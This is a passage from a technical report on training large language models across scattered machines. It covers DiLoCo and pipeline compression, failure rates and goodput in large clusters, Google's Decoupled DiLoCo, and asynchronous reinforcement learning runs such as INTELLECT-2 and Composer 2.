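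That is half the earlier figure, with exchanges every 30 updates instead of every 500. It still assumes that someone with a home internet connection has a copy of the model.

### How memory limits the model

During its local updates, a DiLoCo replica needs the three numbers per parameter that AdamW stores, plus the gradient. At four bytes each, that makes 16 bytes, so

largest model ≈ memory of one node / 16 bytes per parameter.

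| Node | Memory | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| One consumer GPU | 24 GB | 1.5 billion parameters |
| One workstation GPU | 48 GB | 3 billion |
| Server with eight 80 GB GPUs | 640 GB | 40 billion |

Each replica of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 10.7 terabytes of memory, or 134 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Shorter number formats would reduce this, but activations also take up memory. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that DiLoCo needed 55 gigabytes per GPU for a model with only 2 billion parameters.

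Adding nodes does not allow a larger model, because each node must hold a full copy. A thousand consumer GPUs running DiLoCo can't train a larger model than one of them could alone. SparseLoCo has the same limit, and each node must also store the part of its updates that it hasn't sent, although it can keep this in ordinary computer memory during the local updates. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant spread a full copy of the model over at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs in one place.

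### Pipelines over slow links

In pipeline parallelism, each node holds only a few consecutive layers of the model, called a stage, instead of a full copy. For every token, one activation per unit of the model's width crosses each boundary between stages, and one gradient for each activation comes back. With 16-bit numbers and a width of 4,096, that is 8 kilobytes per token in each direction, no matter how many layers a stage contains.

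In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) describe the consequence for large models as a square-cube law. In their simplified pipeline, each stage multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations, and sends n² numbers to the next stage. As with a chip and its memory, the arithmetic grows faster than the traffic, so if n doubles, the same chip needs a link only half as fast.

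The same reasoning gives a formula for real models. A typical layer has about 12 × width² parameters, and training takes six operations per parameter and token. Each token sends 16 × width bits in each direction. Dividing one by the other gives

link speed needed ≈ chip speed / (4.5 × layers per stage × width).

A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second on a four-layer stage needs about 1.4 gigabits per second in each direction if the model's width is 4,096, and about 0.45 if the width is 12,288, as in GPT-3.

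Ryabinin and colleagues measured the effect on V100 GPUs with 500-megabit links. The table gives the share of time the GPUs spent computing. In the first three rows, each GPU held one layer.

| Model | Width | No added delay | 100 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 768 | 18% | 3% |
| Larger BERT type | 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-3 layers | 12,288 | 82% | 60% |
| Three layers per GPU, 8-bit activations | 4,096 | 90% | 72% |

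The law holds only if nodes have enough memory for the wider layers. One GPT-3 layer has 1.8 billion parameters and needs 29 gigabytes by the 16-byte rule. In a related test, Ryabinin and colleagues had to move the optimiser's data out of the GPUs to make such layers fit. If memory per node is fixed, doubling the width leaves room for only a quarter as many layers, and by the formula above the node needs a link twice as fast. Wide models are therefore better suited to a few large nodes than to many small ones.

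Ryabinin and colleagues built SWARM, in which several nodes hold each stage of the model and a batch can go to any of them. Nodes with the same stage average their gradients, so each node exchanges gradients only for its own part of the model. The team trained on 400 low-end T4 GPUs for about four weeks, with links below 200 megabits per second. The loss fell about as fast as in a data-parallel run on 128 A100s.

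That model's design helped a great deal. It had 1 billion parameters, but all 16 layers in a stage shared one set of parameters, so it needed as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter model. Each node therefore did more computing for every byte it sent. The pipeline ran at 92% of the speed it would have had with a perfect network. With ordinary layers, it ran at 46% on T4s and 32% on the faster A100s.

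### Subspace networks

Rounding activations to eight bits halves the traffic, but heavier compression is riskier for activations than for gradients because later layers compute with the inaccurate values and the errors accumulate. Error feedback can't correct these errors, because the next batch contains different text.

*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) instead constrains the model so that its activations can be compressed without loss. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the third always equals the sum of the first two. The sender can transmit only (2, 5), and the receiver can reconstruct (2, 5, 7) exactly. Such activations lie in a two-dimensional subspace of a three-dimensional space.

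A subspace network fixes such a subspace before training. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the values it receives, so if every layer's result stays within the subspace, the running sum does too. The gradients sent back through the model are compressed in the same way. For a model with a width of 4,096, sending 41 numbers per token instead of 4,096 would cut the traffic a hundredfold, the largest saving that Ramasinghe and colleagues report. The 1.4 gigabits per second in the earlier example would fall to 14 megabits per second, which a home connection can manage. Their models, with around a billion parameters, trained as well over 80-megabit-per-second links as ordinary models did over 100-gigabit-per-second links.

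The drawback is that layers can pass information to one another only through the subspace, and this restriction might harm larger models more. The best evidence at scale comes from Pluralis-8B, the 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues trained with Agora. Its final loss was close to that of a single-site reference run. They split the model into seven stages of about 1.2 billion parameters each, so a node needed about 20 gigabytes by the 16-byte rule, compared with 138 for the whole model.

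Agora also reduces the traffic between nodes that hold the same stage. Each node makes its own updates, and from time to time the nodes average a small, fixed fraction of their parameters in the background. There is still a delay because each piece of a batch makes 12 trips between stages. At 50 milliseconds per trip, a piece spends 0.6 seconds in transit, and the nodes must have other pieces to work on in the meantime.

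### Placing experts on different nodes

A mixture-of-experts model offers another way to save memory. In SPES, the method from Zhang and colleagues, each node trains the shared layers and a few of the experts. The node also keeps the weights of the other experts, because its text still has to pass through them, but it leaves those weights fixed and stores no gradients or running averages for them. After H updates, the nodes average the shared layers and copy each expert from the node that trained it.

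Zhang and colleagues used SPES to train a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 experts on 16 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. SPES needed 35 gigabytes per GPU, compared with 55 for DiLoCo, and cut communication by a third. Each expert learns only from the text on its own node, so the nodes blend similar experts early in training. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, this blending raised the average benchmark score from 49.0% to 51.0%. A centrally trained model scored 50.0%, and one trained with DiLoCo scored 49.8%.

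With the same memory per node, SPES can train a model at most four times as large as DiLoCo can, because DiLoCo stores four numbers per parameter on every node and SPES still stores one of them, the weight. The paper describes the GPUs as connected over the internet, but the links carried 13 to 17 gigabits per second, more than 200 times the speed of a typical home upload.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

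The table separates tests that had a comparable baseline from larger runs that did not.

| Combination | Largest test with a comparable baseline | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| DeMo, exchange after every update | 1.2 billion parameters | 40 billion (Consilience) |
| SparseLoCo: local updates, top-k, two-bit values | 2 billion, 16 replicas | 72 billion, up to 20 replicas |
| SparseLoCo with Streaming DiLoCo's fragments | 1 billion, 8 replicas | Same |
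| Pipeline with 8-bit activations | 1 billion shared parameters, 400 GPUs | Same |
| Pipeline with subspace compression and sparse averaging | 8.6 billion, 7 stages | Same |
| Experts on different nodes, local updates | 1 billion | 9 billion |

Some methods can be combined without raising the loss. Adding Streaming DiLoCo's fragments to SparseLoCo cut peak traffic to a third and left the loss at 2.51. SparseLoCo also worked on a small mixture-of-experts model, with a loss of 2.741 compared with 2.739 for AdamW.

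Other techniques interfere with each other. DeMo's cosine transform lowered DeMo's loss from 2.87 to 2.83, but adding it to SparseLoCo raised SparseLoCo's loss from 2.72 to 2.75. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues, 2025) added DeMo's compression to DiLoCo in a three-layer language model. With two workers, traffic fell 14-fold compared with DiLoCo at the same synchronization interval, and perplexity rose by 0.4%. With four workers, traffic fell only eightfold and perplexity rose by 6%.

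None of these tests combines SparseLoCo with a compressed pipeline, although a run with many replicas, each too large for one node, would need something similar. Agora comes closest, but it uses a different averaging method and a model about one-eightieth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

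## Keeping a run going when machines fail

The calculations so far mostly assume that every chip keeps working. In a very large cluster something is nearly always breaking, because the time between failures shrinks as the cluster grows:

time between failures of a cluster = time between failures of one chip / number of chips.

If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1,000 chips has a failure about every nine hours, and a cluster of 2.4 million has one every 13 seconds. In an ordinary training run, each failure stops every chip. The usual measure of the damage is goodput, the share of allocated machine time that goes into useful training steps.

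### Failure rates in large runs

The best-known record of failures during training comes from Meta's Llama 3 405B run in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. Meta still kept goodput above 90% by automating recovery.

Two other papers give newer figures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok. The last column of the table inverts the formula to give the average GPU running time per interruption. It assumes eight GPUs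 per server at Meta and leaves out ByteDance's planned restarts.

| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Goodput | GPU running time per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | Over 90% | 5.8 years |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 | 14 hours | Up to 97% | 15 years |
| Meta's recurring job, 2026 | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% | 9.5 years |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% (calculated) | 3.4 years |

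The last two rows imply different failure rates per GPU. At the rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes, not every 18. Salpekar and colleagues base the 18-minute figure on production data, so the larger cluster may have been less reliable.

Newer chips can be less reliable than older ones. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which H100 GPUs had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory. Memory was also the most common cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, at 23%. Network links fail too. *MCCL* (2026) reports an estimate that even if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first link failure within half an hour.

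### Checkpoints and spare machines

To avoid losing everything, a run regularly saves a checkpoint. According to *MoFa* (2025), this contains the parameters, the optimiser's state and the seeds of the random-number generators. At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of Llama 3 405B would take up about 5 terabytes. After a failure, the operator finds the faulty machine, replaces it, reconnects the cluster, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the lost work. On average a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints, so

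time lost per failure ≈ restart time + half the time between checkpoints.

Wan and colleagues mention 30 minutes as a common interval between checkpoints. If a restart took ten minutes, each failure would lose 25 minutes on average. At Llama 3's failure rate, those losses would add up to about 13% of the run. With a failure every 18 minutes, the run would make little progress, because about four in five attempts would fail before they reached the next checkpoint.

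Saving more often also slows training, because the GPUs normally wait during each save. In ByteDance's test on 16,384 GPUs, an ordinary save after every update stopped training for 13 seconds each time and cut its speed by more than half. ByteDance's own system copies the state to ordinary computer memory, and from there to other machines, while the GPUs keep working. With it, saving after every update slowed training by less than 1%.

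Finding the fault takes up much of the restart time. When there is a clear error message, ByteDance needs about a minute to notice the failure and 2 to 15 minutes to trace it. When a job hangs, the communication software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before it reports a problem. In hard cases ByteDance removes a whole pipeline group, eight machines in the 9,600-GPU run, even though only one or two of them are usually faulty. Spare machines that have already passed their checks then take over. For a job on 1,024 machines, four spares cover 99% of cases. Using spares made restarts up to 11 times faster than sending the whole job back to the scheduler.

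Many failures can be fixed without a spare machine. *Leto* reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 23% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs.

A restart also takes longer in a larger cluster, because every machine takes part in it. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At 100,000 GPUs, a full restart took up to ten minutes despite a great deal of work to shorten it. With a failure every 18 minutes, that gives

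goodput = (18 − 10) / 18 = 44%,

before counting the work lost since the last checkpoint. With a failure every 50 minutes, the same restart would give 80%. The case for a different method at this size therefore depends heavily on which failure rate is right.

### Slow machines and elastic training

A machine can hold up a run without failing. In data parallelism, every update takes as long as the slowest machine needs, because the all-reduce has to wait for all the gradients. Suppose each of 10,000 machines is late for one update in 10,000. All of them are on time for only

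(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

of updates. Some delays also last. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion persist for 72 minutes on average. If one such slowdown makes updates take 10% longer, the whole cluster loses the equivalent of six or seven minutes.

A machine that disappears is worse because, as Avraham and colleagues explain, standard software stalls the exchange until a time limit expires and then ends the whole job. That makes it useless for a run that volunteers join and leave at will.

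Elastic training drops the group of chips that contains the failure and continues with the rest. Google used a version of it for Gemini 2.5. In Meta's version, described by Salpekar and colleagues, the group dropped is a whole replica. Meta divided about 98,000 GPUs in four buildings into 12 replicas. When a GPU fails, the other 11 replicas repeat the interrupted update if necessary and continue training while the twelfth restarts. To rejoin, the restarted replica copies the latest parameters from a healthy one while the others compute their next gradients. It contributes a gradient of zero to the all-reduce and receives the same total as the others, so it has the same parameters after the update.

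The team tried this once at full size, in a short run of a model with several trillion parameters, by shutting down one replica on purpose. They calculate that goodput would rise to 80%. In this calculation a repair takes ten minutes, but all the GPUs stop for only three of them:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%.

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.) The three-minute figure seems to depend on two software fixes that the team had not yet retested at that size. In the test, handling the failure took about three minutes and letting the replica back in took another 100 seconds. With those delays, goodput would be 72%.

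While a replica is missing, each update uses less data. To see whether this harms the model, the team trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 GPUs and removed up to three replicas at once, for up to 4,000 updates. They found no lasting effect. Using more and smaller replicas would reduce the effect of each failure, but every replica must hold the model's complete state, so the team settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

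### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Elastic training still stops every chip while the system notices a failure and regroups. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, avoids this pause by letting replicas train without waiting for one another. It builds on Streaming DiLoCo, which still needs every replica for each exchange. In the new version, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, each replica deals with a central synchroniser instead:

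1. Every replica trains on its own data. After each update, it reports how many updates it has made and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. The model has 24 fragments, and one is due for exchange at each step. The synchroniser waits until a minimum number of replicas, called the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments, the quorum was one.
3. It waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that more replicas can take part.
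4. It collects the fragment from the replicas that have reported, takes a weighted average of their changes and applies DiLoCo's outer step.
5. It sends out the new fragment, and each replica overwrites its own copy when the new one arrives.

The grace window costs no computing time as long as it fits into time that the exchange would not use anyway. Each exchange has two steps in which to finish, so

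spare time = 2 × time per step − time to reach the quorum − time to exchange the fragment.

If a step takes five seconds, the quorum one second and the exchange three, there are six seconds to spare, and the grace window must be shorter than that.

The weights stop slow or damaged replicas from pulling the average too far. Each replica's weight is

tokens × (tokens / updates).

Suppose replica A has made 24 updates on a million tokens each. Its weight is its total tokens times its tokens per update, both in millions, or 24 × 1 = 24. Replica B runs at half the speed and has made 12 such updates, so its weight is 12 × 1 = 12. Replica C has lost half its chips and has made 24 updates on half a million tokens each. It has processed as many tokens as B, but its weight is only 12 × 0.5 = 6 because its batches were smaller.

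Douillard, Rush and colleagues also changed how the synchroniser averages. As in Streaming DiLoCo, plain averaging shrinks the replicas' changes. With 16 replicas, it shrinks them to about a quarter of their length. The team instead averages directions and lengths separately, then gives the average direction the average length. With 16 replicas, doing this for everything except the model's embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers) raised the mean score on seven image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. The team also tried Iso-C, the merging method behind IsoLoCo, and found it worse than plain averaging. Their replicas merge a fragment at almost every step, which may explain why their result differs from Horoi and colleagues'.

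A replica that pauses briefly resumes with slightly outdated parameters, and new fragments gradually replace them. If the pause is long, the replica copies the state of a healthy replica while the rest of the system keeps training.

### The simulated goodput

The team estimated goodput at sizes it could not test by simulating clusters in which each chip fails once a year and regrouping takes tens of seconds. The first row below comes from the failure formula. In the two single-group rows, all chips train together by data parallelism.

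| | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.5 minutes | 53 seconds | 26 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Single group, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Single group, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 replicas | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 replicas | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 replicas | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 replicas | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

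In these numbers, a run with M independent replicas has about the same goodput as one elastic group with 1/M as many chips. For example, splitting 2.4 million chips into 16 replicas gives each replica 150,000 chips. The run's goodput is 86%, close to the 88% for a single group of 150,000 chips.

The "strictly zero global downtime" claimed in the paper's abstract means that at least part of the system is always training. With eight replicas and 1.2 million chips, the system meets that standard but still wastes 12% of its machine time.

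One failure per chip per year is a pessimistic assumption. At Llama 3's failure rate, the 3.7 million GPUs in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would have a failure every 49 seconds, which is close to the rate in the column for 600,000 chips. In that column, 16 replicas would raise goodput from 69% to 96%. The restart times, however, look optimistic. A goodput of 72% with a failure every 3.5 minutes means that each failure wastes about a minute, while Meta needed up to ten minutes for a full restart at 100,000 GPUs. Slower recovery would lower all the goodput figures, especially for a single large group.

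The gain in goodput also has to exceed DiLoCo's replica penalty:

net gain = ratio of goodputs / replica penalty.

With 1.2 million simulated chips, eight replicas do 88/58 = 1.52 times as much useful work as one elastic group. The results of Charles and colleagues imply a penalty factor of about 1.25 for eight replicas of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, which would reduce the advantage to a factor of 1.21. With 150,000 chips, the ratio is 1.11, and the same penalty would turn the gain into a loss of about 11%. The penalty is probably smaller for larger models and may differ for Decoupled DiLoCo. Meta's elastic method avoids the penalty because its replicas exchange gradients after every update, so it may be the better choice for clusters of around 100,000 chips.

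### What ran on real chips

The physical experiments used roughly a thousand chips. The simulator produced a list of failures for a much larger cluster, and whenever a group of chips failed in the simulation, the team reduced the real run's batch in proportion. The goodput figures for large clusters are therefore simulated, but the test scores come from models the team actually trained.

The table gives average scores on seven text tests and seven image tests. The dense model has 5 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model has 2.8 billion active parameters and trained on 170 billion tokens. Decoupled DiLoCo used eight replicas.

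| Model | Method | Simulated failures | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Data parallelism | None | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Dense | Elastic data parallelism | As with 1.2 million chips | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Dense | Decoupled DiLoCo | None | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Dense | Decoupled DiLoCo | As with 1.2 million chips | 69.8 | 58.6 |
| Mixture of experts | Data parallelism | None | 68.4 | 54.9 |
| Mixture of experts | Decoupled DiLoCo | None | 67.9 | 55.1 |
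| Mixture of experts | Decoupled DiLoCo | As with 1.2 million chips | 68.4 | 54.3 |

The differences within each type of model are below one point, and they don't consistently favour either method. This is good evidence that failures do no serious harm to models of this size. But it can't rule out a moderate replica penalty, because by the earlier conversion a 10% penalty corresponds to a rise in loss of less than half a percent, and these scores are too noisy to reveal a change that small.

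Using more replicas may lower model quality. For a 2-billion-parameter model trained with failures as frequent as in a cluster of 2.4 million chips, going from 2 to 16 replicas raised goodput from 54% to 86%, but the average text score fell from 54.4 to 53.4 and the image score from 37.2 to 34.3. The team expects larger models and more training data to reduce this loss.

Another test mixed two generations of Google's TPU chips. Four replicas ran on TPU v5p and four on another type, listed as v5e in the paper's text but v6e in its results table. The slowest replica was 18% slower than the fastest, and the team artificially varied the speeds by a further 10%.

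| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 replicas | No | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 of 8 replicas | No | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 of 8 replicas | Yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With a quorum of one and no grace window, the synchroniser usually merged one replica at a time, and the model was much worse. Adding the grace window restored the model's quality without leaving chips idle. An operator could therefore add older chips to a run without slowing the newer ones, though this test trained a model with only 2 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens.

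The team also spread eight replicas of a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, and these trained about as fast as replicas in a single data centre.

### Errors that the simulation leaves out

The simulated chips only stop or slow down, but real chips sometimes also return wrong answers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed it for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, silent corruption and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, after investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

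Such errors spread because an all-reduce mixes one machine's bad gradient into every copy of the model. They are also hard to find. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool detects only 70% of cases at ByteDance.

The weight Decoupled DiLoCo gives each replica would not guard against wrong results, because it depends on how much text the replica has processed and not on whether its results are right. Averaging the lengths of the replicas' changes separately from their directions wouldn't contain a huge error either, since one enormous change raises the average length. The synchroniser could in principle compare the changes and reject an outlier before merging them, but a small error might still pass.

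The synchroniser can also fail. It runs on ordinary processors, with one part for each replica, and the team expects these to be much more stable than the training chips. The replicas never wait for the synchroniser, so they could keep training through a short outage, but in a long one they would diverge, and the operator might have to go back to a checkpoint. The simulated failures affect only the training chips, so the goodput table does not include the effect of a synchroniser outage.

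The simulator also treats chip failures as independent, but a broken switch or a power cut disables many machines at once. ByteDance's tests allow for switch failures that remove 32 machines together. If each replica has its own site, a power cut at one site stops only one replica, but a network problem could delay several. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* lists such correlated delays among the unsolved problems in low-communication training.

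Neither Google nor Meta reports a long run with its method at full size. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement, still calls tight synchronisation "highly effective" for today's leading models and presents the new method as preparation for larger systems.

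## Reinforcement learning across scattered machines

Nearly all the training runs described so far were pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and a trainer adjusts the model's weights (parameters) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL is easier to spread over distant machines than pretraining because much of the computing goes into writing the attempts, and the machines that write them, called generators, don't need to exchange anything with one another.

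### What travels in one step

In GRPO, a common RL method, the trainer compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem and gets four right, scoring one point for each. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. (The original method also divides these numbers by the spread of the scores.) The trainer then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts get the same score, they all count as zero and have no effect on training.

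Generators send their attempts to the trainer, which sends back new weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run by Prime Intellect that used 4,096 attempts per step. At 10,000 tokens per attempt and four bytes per token, these would take up about 160 megabytes. The weights of the 32-billion-parameter model took up 62 gigabytes, and every generator needed a full copy.

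An attempt depends only on the problem and the weights, so generators never have to wait for each other. Prime Intellect benefited from this with its next model, INTELLECT-3. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that output soon stopped growing when many generator nodes ran as one coordinated service, but grew in proportion to the number of nodes when each ran as a separate server.

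Generators also need less memory than trainers because they don't store gradients or optimiser state. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes, whereas training the model takes 512 gigabytes by the rule of 16 bytes per parameter.

### Asynchronous training

In synchronous RL, the generators wait for new weights and the trainer waits for new attempts. In asynchronous RL, the generators keep producing attempts with older weights while the trainer works and the new weights are in transit.

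In an INTELLECT-2 run with fairly short attempts, sending the weights took 14 minutes, collecting enough checked attempts took another 22, and the trainer's work took 22. Each step would take 58 minutes if these stages ran one after another, or about 22 minutes if they overlapped fully.

The drawback is staleness, because the attempts come from a model that the trainer has since updated:

age of attempts in steps ≈ (time to send weights + time to write and check attempts) / time per step.

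For this run, the formula gives (14 + 22) / 22 = 1.6 steps. For the main run, which had longer attempts, it gives (14 + 29) / 21 = 2.0. Jaghouar and colleagues trained on attempts about two steps old. Staleness also occurs within a single building, because it grows whenever attempts take longer to write or the trainer gets faster.

### What staleness costs

An older model's attempts contain mistakes that the current model may no longer make. If the two models differ too much, training can become unstable.

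Training on attempts a few steps old seems to do little harm. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on attempts up to four steps old, and its scores rose as fast as in synchronous training. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a recommended limit of eight steps. Step counts are hard to compare between papers, though, because a step can contain several updates. Each INTELLECT-2 step contained eight, so attempts two steps old were about 16 updates old.

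The small test is weak evidence for large models. It limited the text to 2,048 tokens, while the main run targeted up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning. In other tests by the same team, gradients kept growing in 32-billion-parameter models but stayed stable in smaller ones. The team does not attribute this to staleness, but without a synchronous run at 32 billion parameters, there is no way to tell how much staleness hurt training.

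One way to keep training stable is to limit how strongly a single token can affect an update. GRPO multiplies each token's effect by a ratio:

ratio = token's probability under the current weights / its probability under reference weights.

Standard GRPO sets an upper limit on this ratio for tokens in good attempts but not for tokens in bad ones. If the probability of a token in a bad attempt has risen from 0.1% to 10%, the ratio is 100, and the update can be large enough to damage the model. Jaghouar and colleagues capped the ratio at 4 for bad attempts, which made training much more stable. However, they measured the ratio against the trainer's weights at the start of the step, not the older weights that generated the attempt. The cap therefore limits drift during the step's eight updates but does not correct for the age of the attempts.

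Newer systems reduce the staleness itself. In INTELLECT-3, generators paused mid-attempt, loaded new weights and continued, so the later tokens came from a newer version of the model. The system discarded attempts that spanned too many versions.

### INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3

In December 2025, Epoch AI described INTELLECT-2 as the largest RL run over the internet so far, with more than 800 nodes. Prime Intellect updated the model's weights on a trusted cluster and distributed them through relay servers. Outside contributors, who could join or leave at any time, used their machines to generate the model's attempts at the training tasks.

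A contributor might cheat by using a smaller model, so each generator also sent a compact record of the model's internal values. Checkers recomputed these values for a random sample of attempts. Checking could be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the model can process a finished text all at once instead of one token at a time. A fixed formula assigned the problems, so contributors could not choose easy ones.

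Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used 4.5 times as much compute as training, or 82% of the total. That share is surprisingly high, because writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so the generators would have had to write 13 or 14 tokens for every token the trainer used. The system discarded groups of attempts that all got the same score, which accounts for some of the difference. The ratio may also be based on the machines' capacity rather than the operations they performed. Generation uses GPUs inefficiently because they spend much of their time reading weights from memory.

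The finished model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. It scored 78.8 on the 2024 AIME mathematics test, up from 76.6, and 67.8 on a coding test, up from 66.1, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. QwQ-32B had already gone through a lot of RL, which left less room for improvement. The run is good evidence that the system works over the internet, but weak evidence that it can produce large gains.

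INTELLECT-3 was larger, with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on up to 512 H200 GPUs. Epoch AI reports that the training was centralised, so it shows that asynchronous RL works at this size, but not whether it would over the internet.

### Sending only the weights that change

Sending the full weights of the largest models is slow. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that sending a trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions would take 87.5 minutes. Several groups found in 2026 that nearly all of this traffic is unnecessary.

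The trainer stores each weight as a 32-bit number, but generators usually receive it in BF16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. For a weight of 0.75, the next larger BF16 value is about 0.004 away, while a typical RL update changes the weight by about 0.000003. It would take about 650 updates in the same direction to move the weight halfway to the next value, where the rounded value changes. For a weight of 0.01, it would take about ten.

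As a result, about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same after each update. Miahi and Belilovsky measured this in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 98% stayed the same in models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. The trainer therefore needs to send only the changed values and their positions. Unlike the compression methods for pretraining, this gives the generators exactly the weights that a full transfer would have given them.

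Hu and colleagues cut traffic only 32- to 54-fold before general-purpose compression, and 60- to 101-fold after it, because the positions take up space too. In a live internet run with 7-billion-parameter models, Miahi and Belilovsky sent about 108 megabytes per update instead of 14 gigabytes.

A hundredfold saving would have cut INTELLECT-2's 14-minute transfer to about eight seconds. At 60 megabits per second, the home upload speed used earlier, the transfer would take 83 seconds instead of 2.3 hours. Relays can save more. In *AuroraRL* (2026), one generator in each region receives the changes and passes them to its neighbours, so the changes cross the long-distance link only once per region.

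These updates are harder to manage than full copies because each one fits only the version of the weights from which the trainer computed it. A generator that misses an update must catch up before it can apply the next. Jiang and colleagues also had to design a way to repair a generator that fails halfway through an update and is left with a mixture of old and new weights.

### A trillion-parameter run across regions

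Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, used this approach on a much larger model, with 1.04 trillion parameters. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL using GPUs in three regions. Generators in the United States and Europe downloaded the weight changes from ordinary cloud storage after every step. The changes came to "a handful of gigabytes", while a full copy of the model would be about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter. Some supporting services failed during the run, in a few cases completely, without stopping the training job.

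Generators may also need to send more than the text of their attempts, as they did in this run. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, and small rounding differences can make the trainer send a token to different experts than the generator did. To prevent this, the generators reported which experts they had used for every token in every expert layer. In a model with 60 such layers and eight experts per token, this would add 480 labels per token. At two bytes per label, the 160 megabytes of attempts in the earlier example would grow to about 39 gigabytes. Many generators would share this traffic, but it would no longer be negligible.

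All of Composer 2's generators were in professional data centres. The run is strong evidence that one company can spread generation across continents, but it provides little evidence about generation on volunteers' home computers.

### Why the trainer is harder to spread

Composer 2's weight updates still happened in one tightly linked training cluster. Trainers in different places would have to exchange gradients, and Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of gradient values are non-zero, so sending only the non-zero ones barely reduces the data sent.

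They therefore tried DiLoCo for RL, with four trainers and models of up to 7 billion parameters. In most cases it did about as well as ordinary data parallelism. With error feedback, they could also avoid sending changes too small to alter the rounded weights. This cut each trainer's message for the 7-billion-parameter model from 30.5 to 1.77 gigabytes without worsening the final results.

However, the trainers could make only four to eight updates between exchanges, compared with 30 to 500 in the pretraining experiments. The generators received new weights only after each exchange, so longer intervals made their attempts too stale. The table shows the link speed needed to keep GPUs busy 90% of the time, with 50 seconds of computing between exchanges.

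| Traffic for a 7-billion-parameter model | Full transfer | Changed values only |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer to generator | 20 Gbit/s | 0.2 Gbit/s |
| Trainer to trainer, with DiLoCo | 44 Gbit/s | 2.6 Gbit/s |

Even after compression, linking trainers takes 13 times as much bandwidth as supplying generators.

### How much compute could move

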